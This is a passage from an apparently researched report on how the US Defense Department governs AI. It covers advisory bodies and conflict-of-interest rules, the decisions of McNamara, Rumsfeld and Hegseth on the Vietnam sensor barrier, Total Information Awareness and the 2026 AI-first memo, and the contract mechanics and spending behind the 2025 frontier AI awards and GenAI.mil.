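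The government first argued that the commission was not an agency, so the Freedom of Information Act did not apply. McFadden rejected this in December 2019. The government then argued that the commission, being an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too, in June 2020. The commission's job was to study a subject and make recommendations, as an advisory committee does, and it could not make binding decisions or compel anyone to testify. Congress had also exempted another commission from the Advisory Committee Act in the same law, which suggests it would have exempted this one if it had intended to.

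The commission scheduled its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020, sixteen months after it started work and about eight months before its final report (EPIC, 2020). The original law would have closed the commission that October, leaving the public only a few months to watch, but Congress extended it. The two sides settled what was left of the case in July 2021, four months after the recommendations were published, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

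EPIC won nearly everything it asked for, but the commission still spent its first year choosing its subjects in private. The Advisory Committee Act gives private parties no right to sue under it, so EPIC had to use mandamus, an older procedure in which a court orders an official to perform a duty. The right to watch an advisory committee is therefore most useful to an organisation that has its own lawyers and is willing to wait.

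### Knowledge, conflicts and the revolving door

Defenders of such appointments usually argue that only insiders understand the technology. They are partly right, because the people who train the largest models know unpublished things about them, and a panel without such people might recommend something impossible.

American ethics law allows people with industry ties to advise the government, within limits. A criminal statute forbids government employees, including most part-time advisers, to work on a particular matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. An official can waive the rule for a committee member by certifying that the need for that person outweighs the possible conflict. Committee members may also advise on questions that affect a whole industry, as long as their own employer has no special stake. An executive at a cloud company would normally have to stay out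 of a discussion of one cloud contract, but could advise the Pentagon to buy more cloud computing in general. Most members disclose their finances confidentially, so outsiders cannot check how well these rules work.

Parnas is also a counterexample to the defence's assumption that knowledge and financial interest always come together. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review the design of a new computer, which he thought was incredibly inept. He joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in campaigning against it, and they took several years to persuade senior officers that the project was a waste of money. According to Parnas, contractors and civil servants had come to see the computer as good for their careers. He and his allies knew the technology as well as its supporters did, but their jobs did not depend on the project. Government laboratories and universities can still supply some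 advisers like this, but they are harder to find for frontier AI because companies employ so many of the people who know how to build it and pay them so well.

The movement of staff between the Pentagon and its suppliers is a further complication. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that 14 large contractors had employed 1,718 former defence officials in 2019 who had held senior or acquisition jobs and left the department within the previous five years. The figure shows that such moves are common, but not what anyone did, or expected to do, in return for a job. It also leaves out people who move from contractors to the department, as Stanley did from Amazon.

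In June 2025, the Army commissioned four executives as reserve officers, including Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, and Andrew Bosworth, who holds the same post at Meta. They advise the Army part-time while keeping their careers in industry. Conflict-of-interest law limits what they can work on, but a reserve officer can advise a general without the charter, announced meetings and public papers of an advisory committee. If Sankar tells the Army that it needs better software for sorting intelligence, he may well be right, but the advice could also benefit Palantir, which sells such software.

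### Whether advisers check a programme or promote it

Advisory bodies have both promoted military technology programmes and scrutinised them. The JASON group of academic scientists proposed an electronic barrier for the Vietnam War, while a committee on technology and privacy reviewed the Total Information Awareness surveillance programme after the public had objected to it. Some bodies have done both in a single report, as the Eastport Group did when it condemned contractors' designs for the Strategic Defense Initiative but endorsed the goal of missile defence.

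That combination is probably the most common because of how officials set up panels. A sponsor who has already chosen a goal benefits from experts who can spot a bad design, but has little reason to pay for a study of whether to give up the goal. Members who doubt the goal are less likely to accept an invitation, and a member who changes his mind can resign, as Parnas did. His resignation warned the public, but it also meant that the panel lost its firmest critic before the others wrote their conclusions.

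The Defense Innovation Board's ethical principles were meant to restrain how the armed forces use AI. They also made military AI programmes easier to defend at a time when many engineers at technology firms objected to military work. One principle, "governable", includes being able to switch off a system that malfunctions. Such a principle restrains a programme only if someone tests for it and can delay a system that fails. The board had no power to test systems or delay them.

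### The boards in 2026

On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Defense Science Board had advised the department on technical questions for 70 years. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) blamed an "alphabet‑soup era" of indecisive, overlapping groups for delays in getting results to the troops. The department expects one board to give faster and clearer advice.

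Merging the boards may well help. Two boards that study the same thing waste time, and an official who receives conflicting reports can pick the convenient one. When it later announced a second round of appointments, the Department of War described the merger as "replacing competing recommendations with fast, coherent guidance". But conflicting reports also reveal that experts disagree, and the studies of missile-defence software show why Congress might want to know that. A single board can still publish a dissent if its members insist on one.

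That round brought the board to 33 members. The department said it had picked the new members for their "disruptive mindset and commitment to the American warfighter", criteria that fit poorly with a job that may include advising it to slow down. The announcement lists names without employers and refers readers to the board's website for more. Several members have worked for both the department and the defence industry. Steven Walker ran DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, and then became chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin. David Norquist was deputy secretary of defence and later led the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. Another member, Shaun Maguire, is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that has invested in SpaceX. The list also includes eight retired officers and several former officials, so investors are far from a majority.

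Congress set the board's first tasks, which concern a missile-test range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The board will also look at how the department delivers and secures its software. None of this is specifically about AI, although faster software delivery would affect nearly all of the department's AI programmes.

The board's place in the department may matter more than its membership. According to Air University, it was formed by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO reports to him too, and his office contains a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. When Hegseth announced the team in January, he included testing and evaluation among the barriers he would now treat as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also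 promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". A board in this position would need more courage to tell Michael that an AI system requires another year of tests than to tell him that a supplier's design is poor.

Even good advice needs funding to be carried out. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out that the merger creating the board followed cuts to research that supports the innovation the board is supposed to speed up.

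Congress has ordered a separate body to study more advanced AI. A Senate bill of July 2025 called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, after the term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The final law, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, gave it a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and required the secretary of defence to establish it by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the committee's purpose still includes examining the military implications of artificial general intelligence.

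The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, are to lead the committee. The other members are mostly senior officials, including the head of the AI office, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Because several members control budgets, they have more power to act on their conclusions than any outside board. They also run the programmes they will assess, and no member represents people who think those programmes are a mistake.

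If all the committee's members are full-time officials, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, and the committee need not announce its meetings or publish its papers. By early December 2026, eight months after the deadline for creating it, there was no public sign that the committee had met, though it may have met in private. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

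## What secretaries of defence decide

A secretary of defence can adopt an advisory body's recommendation, ignore it, or order something that no adviser proposed. American law gives the secretary "authority, direction, and control" over the Department of Defense, subject to the president and to acts of Congress. The secretary's power over an AI programme depends on the kind of decision.

### Which decisions need Congress

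Only Congress can fund a new programme, but it votes research money in large accounts and often doesn't name the projects, so the department can start a small one without a specific vote. Total Information Awareness, a 2002 programme for finding terrorists by searching databases, began this way. Belasco (2003), in *Funding for Total Information Awareness programs*, told Congress that the system appeared neither in statute nor in the committee reports on that year's defence bills. The department normally needs the consent of congressional committees to move large sums between programmes. A secretary can cancel a programme, but under a 1974 law the president has to ask Congress before permanently withholding money it has voted.

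A secretary of defence can create an office by memorandum, as a deputy secretary did when founding Project Maven in 2017. Congress has to agree only if a statute already fixes the office's duties or its place in the hierarchy. The secretary can also replace the department's own advisers without congressional approval.

The secretary can tell officials which terms to demand in new contracts, unless a statute forbids those terms. A firm can refuse to sign, and the department generally needs the firm's agreement to add a term to an existing contract. The secretary can also exclude a supplier from sensitive systems by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that it endangers national security. Hegseth used this designation against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. The law requires a written finding that milder measures would not be enough and notice to congressional committees, but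 not the committees' approval.

### McNamara and the electronic barrier

By 1966 American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for a year without stopping the troops and supplies that reached South Vietnam by the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. In January Roger Fisher, a professor at Harvard Law School, suggested a line of barbed wire and mines instead. Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied that it would need too many troops, take too long and probably fail. Secretary Robert McNamara liked the idea and gave the Army money to begin research anyway, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history.

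That spring, four prominent academics from Harvard and MIT offered to spend the summer studying the technical side of the war, and McNamara asked them to assess a barrier. According to Air Force Magazine (2004), the study drew on 47 members of JASON and 20 analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the think tank that organised JASON. It opened in June at Wellesley, Massachusetts, with ten days of briefings by defence officials. Deitchman, a participant, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members devised the basic scheme in one afternoon at a girls' school.

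*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set out the full design that August. Aircraft would sow small mines called Gravel over the equivalent of a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 wide, to stop troops from opening new trails. They might also scatter aspirin-sized bomblets that would make a loud bang when stepped on, without causing injury. Microphones, adapted from the buoys the Navy used to listen for submarines, would pick up the bangs or the noise of trucks and transmit them to a patrol aircraft. Its crew would call in strikes with cluster bombs, and other aircraft would then lay fresh mines. Each month the barrier would need 20 million Gravel mines, perhaps 25 million bomblets, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 microphones. The scientists estimated the running cost at about $800 million a year, not counting lost aircraft.

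They expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures within months, so the barrier would work only if engineers kept improving it. They wanted the department to learn much more about the trail and to set up a task force for design and experiments. The task force would help the armed forces install the barrier only if the prospects still looked promising after a few months.

They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. If the enemy had 100,000 troops in the South and 5,000 more arrived each month, replacing the whole force would take 20 months. Even if the flow stopped completely, the effect might not show on the battlefield for months, and the enemy also had stored supplies. Commanders might therefore give up on a barrier that worked, or fail to notice that the enemy had found a way round it.

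McNamara sent the concept to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on 3 September. He gave Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird his directive for the project on 15 September, two days before the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) sent their comments. They saw potential in the idea and, according to Nalty, endorsed it on condition that the money did not come from other, possibly more important projects. Nalty writes that McNamara had decided to test the concept before the scientists met. The scientists were well qualified to say that the barrier was a bad idea, but that probably would not have stopped him.

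Starbird's office had a deliberately dull cover name, the Defense Communications Planning Group, and he worked under the director of research in McNamara's office. The scientists had recommended central direction because the equipment had to come from all the services, any of which might have given it a low priority. Central direction also made it harder for opponents, who included every senior commander in the Pacific, to delay the project.

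McNamara planned a ground barrier in the east and an electronic one in Laos. He put the cost at about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*. Fierce North Vietnamese opposition reduced the ground barrier to four separate strongpoints. The electronic barrier, which became known as Igloo White, had its first operational test in late 1967, but commanders then diverted its sensors to defend the Marine base at Khe Sanh. From the autumn of 1968 it guided seven bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt. Aircraft relayed the sensors' signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where an IBM computer helped analysts interpret them. The analysts had charted each sensor's position, so they could tell where something was moving and send aircraft to attack it. Philco-Ford held a contract to maintain equipment. The system cost about $2 billion to set up and at least that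 much again to run.

A sensor could detect a passing truck but could not show that a bomb had destroyed it. People questioned the damage figures even during the campaigns. Colonel William Skliar, who headed the air force's control centre during one of them, complained that pilots bombed the same choke points every dry season until each looked like the surface of the moon, and the trucks still got through. In 1972 General Lucius Clay doubted that sensor records could give peacekeepers "concrete evidence" of a ceasefire violation, though a violation is easier to prove than the destruction of a particular truck in a jungle at night.

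Nalty concludes that the campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He attributes this to the jungle, poor information about the trail, the limits of the technology and North Vietnamese resilience. In the system's defence, it was an early version of the networks of sensors and aircraft that armed forces now use routinely. That counts in favour of the research, but it does not show that running the barrier for four years was worth at least $2 billion.

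McNamara left office in February 1968, about eight months before the first Commando Hunt campaign. Melvin Laird, the second secretary to inherit the system, approved its closure, and the computer shut down at the end of 1972.

### Rumsfeld and Total Information Awareness

In November 2002, reporters travelling to Chile with Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked him about Total Information Awareness, which the press had just discovered. According to the Department of Defense's *Secretary Rumsfeld Media Availability En Route to Chile* (2002), he replied, "I haven't been briefed on it; I'm not knowledgeable about it," and added that anyone with concerns "ought to be able to sleep well tonight."

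DARPA had started the programme that year in response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains the reasoning. The hijackers had taken flying lessons but shown no interest in learning to take off or land, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, and received foreign deposits. None of these actions was necessarily illegal, but together they might have revealed the plot. DARPA wanted software that could find such combinations in huge numbers of records, including visa applications, car rentals and purchases of chemicals. The software would first look for a suspicious pattern and then identify the people in it, whom investigators could pursue by ordinary legal means.

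Most of the records belonged to private companies and concerned people who had done nothing wrong. DARPA therefore also paid for research on a "privacy appliance", a device that would stand between the analyst and the data. Analysts would send it questions and get back summaries without names. It would block questions that could identify ordinary citizens and keep a permanent log of who had asked what. One weakness was that an analyst could still identify someone by combining two harmless answers from separately protected databases.

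At least eight private companies worked on the programme, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Outsourcing Big Brother* (2002). Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the large contractor SAIC, won the $19 million contract to build the prototype. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported that Brian Sharkey, an executive at Hicks, had brought the original idea to defence officials with his friend John Poindexter, a retired admiral. DARPA then hired Poindexter to run the programme, so the two men who had persuaded the government that it needed the system were now on opposite sides of the contract. This does not show that anyone broke a rule in awarding it.

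Even the cost was hard to establish. Two days after Rumsfeld's remarks, one of his under secretaries told reporters that the system would get $10 million that year, while EPIC, the privacy group that later sued the AI commission, counted $245 million over three years. Belasco explained that the $10 million was for joining the system's parts, while DARPA had requested $137.5 million for the whole office that managed them. That office had sixteen projects, nine of them explicitly meant for the system. A legislator who heard only the smaller figure would have badly underestimated the effort.

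Rumsfeld defended the programme by arguing that nobody can predict where research will lead, as the early Internet had shown, and that the department would notice any sensitive problem and take advice on it. This is a fair argument for basic research, but a weaker one for a programme already building a prototype and testing it with intelligence agencies. Rumsfeld had also just admitted not knowing about the programme, so he had no basis for promising that nothing terrible would happen.

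Congress was not reassured. In January 2003 it banned using the system against Americans and ordered work to stop unless DARPA reported on it within 90 days, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. DARPA (2003) delivered the report in May and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name. In February, Rumsfeld had appointed a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee under Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Its eight members included a former attorney general and a former secretary of the Army, but no computer scientist. Their advantage over the Eastport Group of 1985 was that Rumsfeld first asked them whether the department should pursue the goal at all.

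The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) called the programme "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and made twelve recommendations, five of them for the government as a whole. The head of an agency would have to approve each such programme in writing and certify, among other things, that its rate of false alarms was acceptable. That condition is strict, because even a rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag 200,000 people in a search of 200 million adults. Officials would also have to remove names from data where they could, and get a court's permission before searching records that identified Americans. In the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005), John Marsh, the former Army secretary, described the outside checks as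 the strongest and most controversial proposals.

Rumsfeld praised the report as "a substantial contribution", according to the Department of Defense's *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004). Congress had already cut off the money in September 2003. The department's Inspector General, who finished reviewing the program after that vote, did not find that anyone had violated privacy, but thought that DARPA should have dealt with the risk of government abuse earlier. DARPA's director replied that no rule had required a formal privacy assessment. The Inspector General agreed, but said that DARPA should still have done one as a matter of prudence.

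The ban had an exception, in a classified annex, for tools to analyse foreign intelligence on terrorism. National Journal found that two of the programme's most important parts had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the electronic spying agency. The prototype became "Basketball" and another project, Genoa II, became "Topsail". Funding often continued under the same contracts. A Hicks employee reminded colleagues that the old programme "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." In 2006 Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the campaign against the programme, asked the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI whether its projects were continuing elsewhere. Both said they didn't know. A deputy who had recently run the National Security Agency offered to answer in a closed session.

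Congress had written the exception itself, so officials were not simply defying the law. But most of the public debate ended while much of the research continued. The privacy appliance lost its funding, and the National Research Council thought the ban's immediate result was to push the Pentagon's data mining out of public view.

### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth's main decision on AI was a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". He signed it on 9 January 2026, as one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The six-page memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) sent to senior officials and commanders, lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader.

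Three of the projects concern combat. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two more projects are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant will change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That description gives outsiders little idea of what will be built. Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, are for everyday work.

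Hegseth set short deadlines. He gave the services, commands and agencies 30 days to choose at least three further projects each. The seven leaders had six months, until 9 July, to show a first version to its intended users. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them.

Hegseth argues for speed because, he says, commercial models improve so quickly that one a few months old is already behind. But a new model can fail in ways its predecessor did not, so much of the testing has to start again, and a month leaves little time for it. He accepted this openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and which one is larger surely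 depends on the use, since a model that drafts letters badly does much less harm than one that picks the wrong target.

Hegseth's order with the most direct effect on suppliers gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also told the department to use models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". The contract language lets the military use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policies would forbid. The arguments for it are that voters can remove a government but not a software company, and that a commander can hardly consult a supplier's terms in the middle of an operation. The arguments against it are that few laws deal specifically with military AI, and that the department's own lawyers are usually the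 first to interpret them.

Parts of the memorandum would strengthen the department's position with its contractors. It requires programme managers to insist on systems with replaceable parts, documented well enough that another firm can connect to them without the prime contractor's help. If managers enforce this, it should reduce vendor lock-in.

Hegseth cannot remove obstacles set by statute. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's guide for programme managers, describes Hegseth's demand for wartime speed alongside the binding requirements in that year's defence act. A manager who gets a waiver from the under secretary's barrier-removal board must still obey the act.

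### What each secretary could check for himself

McNamara had better information before he decided on the barrier than he later had about its results. The scientists had given him quantities, a cost and a list of ways the barrier could fail, and he could compare their view with that of commanders who disliked the idea. He or his staff could check much of this on paper. The results were harder to check because reports of them came largely from the service doing the bombing. The scientists had asked for a much larger intelligence effort, starting before the barrier went in, to compare traffic before and after. Without a good baseline, nobody could tell from even an honest count of burning trucks how much was still getting through.

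Rumsfeld had more access than he used. He could have asked for a briefing on Total Information Awareness at any time, but as he told reporters, DARPA had "dozens and dozens and dozens" of things going on. No secretary can follow every $10 million project, so he depended on subordinates to recognise the sensitive ones. In this case, the press and Congress forced the issue, and the inspector general examined the programme because three senators had asked for a review.

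Hegseth depends on measurements, and the CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, is in charge of most of them. He told the office, which also has to make the strategy succeed, to devise measures of speed, use and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on the last two. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his team had 30 days to define the measures of speed, according to the Department of War. Use is a poor guide to value, since soldiers will use even a bad program if their commanders tell them to. The monthly reports go to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research, and the only regular report Hegseth himself is due under the memorandum is a quarterly one on new ways of fighting. He did ask for user feedback within days, which could expose a bad tool much faster than anything McNamara had. But he also saw testing as a possible barrier, and independent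 testers are among the few people who can tell a secretary that his own staff are wrong.

The three secretaries faced few personal consequences for the decisions described here. McNamara overruled his commanders and left office before the bombing results came in. Rumsfeld lost the programme but kept his job for another three years, while Poindexter had to resign in August 2003. Hegseth's clause soon met resistance from Anthropic, a supplier that would not agree to every lawful use of its models, and he moved to exclude the company from defence work.

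## How the contracts work

A secretary of defence can give orders to officials, but a supplier generally has to do only what its contract requires. The type of contract determines who pays if the work costs more than planned, how much of the supplier's bookkeeping the government can inspect, and whether a rival can challenge the award. The four frontier AI awards of 2025 used a type that leaves most of this to negotiation.

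### Who pays for an overrun

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum, and the firm keeps the savings if the work costs less than expected or absorbs the extra cost if it costs more. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a fixed price suits work that officials can describe fairly definitely. If they can't, nobody can estimate the cost well enough to set a price, and the agency may have to reimburse costs instead.

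Suppose a firm and the department expect a new intelligence system to cost $100 million to build, and agree on a fee or profit of $8 million, but the work ends up costing $150 million.

| | Cost-reimbursement | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| Government expected to pay | $108 million | $108 million |
| Government actually pays | $158 million | $108 million |
| Result for the firm | $8 million profit | $42 million loss |

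Under a cost-reimbursement contract, taxpayers pay the whole $50 million overrun. The firm's fee stays the same, so it neither gains nor loses by overspending. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm pays for the overrun.

In practice the difference is less clear-cut. A firm on a cost-reimbursement contract can usually stop work when its costs reach the estimate unless the government adds money, so officials would have to choose between paying more and accepting an unfinished system. A firm that expects trouble with a fixed-price job will ask for far more than $108 million. Alternatively, it may bid low and argue later that officials changed the requirements, which would entitle it to a higher price.

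The third type is the other transaction agreement, which is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. Officials and the firm start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and can divide the risk of a cost overrun as they like. The frontier AI awards were for a "fixed amount", so in principle the firms bear any overrun. That protects the department only as far as each agreement defines what the firm must deliver.

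### Audits and protests

Government auditors have the most to check under cost-reimbursement contracts, because the government can be charged for anything the firm spends on the job. Before agreeing to a fixed price, officials can often demand certified data on the firm's costs, unless competition or a commercial market has already set the price. Once the price is agreed, the firm mostly doesn't have to account for what it spends. Many standard contracts for non-commercial goods also require the firm to follow cost accounting standards, which are uniform rules for assigning costs to jobs.

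Other transaction agreements don't automatically include these protections. One official who had run such an agreement for production told GAO that the government would have got a better deal from a standard contract, partly because the firm would have had to reveal more about its costs.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires any agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million to let the head of GAO examine the participants' records. But firms that signed no other agreement allowing government audits in the previous year are exempt, and these are likely to include the newcomers that Congress hoped to attract. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement after notifying Congress and GAO. The right to examine records ends three years after the final payment.

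A firm that loses a bid for a standard contract can protest to the agency, to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or to the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to GAO normally halts the work until GAO rules, which can take 100 days. Losing bidders sometimes abuse this process, but it also makes officials justify their choice to someone outside the department. GAO generally does not hear complaints about who won an other transaction agreement, only about whether the agency was entitled to use one. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about how far they can review these agreements.

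Oracle won one of the rare protests in 2018. The department had given REAN Cloud, a cloud-computing firm, a production agreement worth up to $950 million, which it later cut to $65 million. GAO found that the earlier prototype agreement had not provided for production and that the prototype was unfinished. Congress has since loosened the rules, so officials can now make a follow-on award even if they did not mention one in the original request for proposals.

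### From prototype to production

To begin a prototype agreement, the department issues a solicitation describing a problem or a capability it wants. Firms may reply with a short paper or a presentation instead of a full proposal. Officials can then work out the details directly with a firm, which the rules for standard competitions largely prevent. The Space Force used oral presentations to choose four teams for missile-warning software, and its officials told GAO that this and other shortcuts cut two to three months from a process they had expected to take five months.

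Before making the award, officials must show that the project meets one of four conditions in the U.S. Code:

- At least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants, apart from the government, are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
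- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A firm legally counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has not done defence work under the full cost accounting standards. The category is therefore not limited to start-ups. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, although it received $1.7 billion through these agreements from 2021 to 2024. The legal definition of "prototype" is also broad, and includes a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of civilians already use can be a prototype if the department tries it on military paperwork.

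Larger projects need approval from more senior officials. If the department expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must normally determine in writing that the agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make a similar determination and give the congressional defence committees 30 days' notice.

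Then the firm builds the prototype and the department tries it out. The department decides whether the firm has successfully completed the project, and the statute does not prescribe a test or require an outside examiner. If the firm has succeeded and was originally selected through a competition, the department can give it a production contract without another competition. For a production award above $100 million, a senior official must justify the decision in writing and notify the committees at the time.

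This saves time, but firms that stayed out of a small trial may miss a large contract. The officials who judge the prototype may also have backed it from the start. One of the largest production agreements was for Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The headset had hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled back the programme and planned a new competition. The Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025, according to GAO.

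### What the department cannot count

Other transaction agreements for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default way to buy software under the department's software programme rules, and Trump ordered a wider preference for them in April.

GAO found that the department did not know how often prototypes led to production. Of the 2024 total, more than $16 billion went to prototypes and about $2 billion to production. But many prototypes move into production under standard contracts, which the department did not systematically link to the earlier prototypes, so the spending figures don't show how many succeeded. When the department counted these contracts by hand for Congress, it reported 48 for fiscal year 2023, but only seven were standard production contracts. Officials said they had accidentally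 left a field out of the request for data.

The department also could not always say who did the work. About half the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of firms and universities that a management organisation runs for the government. In 395 of 2,431 records that GAO examined, the department named the management organisation instead of the member doing the work. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements that reported significant participation by nontraditional contractors, but nobody could say how much those contractors received. So the department could not show whether the agreements were putting new equipment into service and bringing in new suppliers, two of their main purposes. It agreed with GAO's recommendations to improve the records.

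GAO also looked at 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production. Officials liked the flexibility of the agreements while the design was changing, but wanted more protection once they were buying in quantity. Some Army officials had intended to keep using the agreements, but their leaders told them the programmes were too expensive for that. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that experienced buyers see prototype agreements as suited to the design stage.

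### Four awards of up to $200 million

The CDAO gave OpenAI a prototype agreement in June 2025 and similar ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The CDAO (2025) announced that each agreement had a $200 million ceiling and that the firms would develop ways of using AI agents in the department's work. News reports often added the ceilings together and described $800 million in awards.

A ceiling is the most that the department can pay under an agreement. The money it has legally committed, called an obligation, can be much smaller. OpenAI's obligation at the time of the award was $1,999,998. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal records, lists the same figure for Anthropic and Google. The fourth agreement went to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco on the same terms, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). xAI evidently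 signed through this company, since it was the only other winner. The department had committed just under $8 million in total, or one percent of the combined ceilings.

Some observers expected the rest to follow quickly. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the award with other large technology contracts, which have large headline values spread over many years, with only a small part guaranteed. OpenAI's work was due to finish in July 2026, so $200 million in about a year seemed possible. But HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026, still shows about $2.0 million in obligations. The award's potential value had risen by one dollar, and its end date had moved to June 2027.

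This record may be out of date, and it does not show how much OpenAI earns from the department, which can also buy its models through other contracts and cloud companies. The firms would compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, so none could count on reaching its ceiling. ExecutiveGov reported that Stanley said in November 2026 that his office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", but on these figures the department had spent hardly any of the money available under the prototype agreements.

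The size of the awards also affected who had to approve them or be notified. At $200 million, each needed a written finding from the head of the contracting office but no advance notice to Congress. A single agreement for $800 million would have needed that notice. The department's wish for four suppliers would explain the split, but it also meant that an $800 million effort could start without advance notice to the congressional committees.

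The department's payments were a poor measure of how much it depended on a model. It committed only $2 million to Anthropic in 2025, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes the company's model Claude as deployed across the department until the end of February 2026, for uses including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the department launched its AI portal, GenAI.mil, which more than three million people can use. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The department planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, but dropped Claude after its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

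The department announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August. By then, both had been cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's security level for sensitive but unclassified data. The launch came almost seven months after the announcement, although Hegseth had asked in January for new models to enter service within 30 days of their public release. The contract type probably was not the main cause of the delay, because OpenAI already had a flexible agreement with the department.

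*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal passed one million users in two months and had almost 1.7 million by July. In September Stanley gave a figure for weekly users, which Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported as more than two million and MeriTalk as up to two million. Stanley said that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had been using AI before the launch. About two-thirds of those eligible now use the portal in a busy week, though we cannot tell from this figure whether they are planning operations or rewording emails. In early reviews, collected in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some users praised it for writing memos and making slides but doubted that it could do much more.

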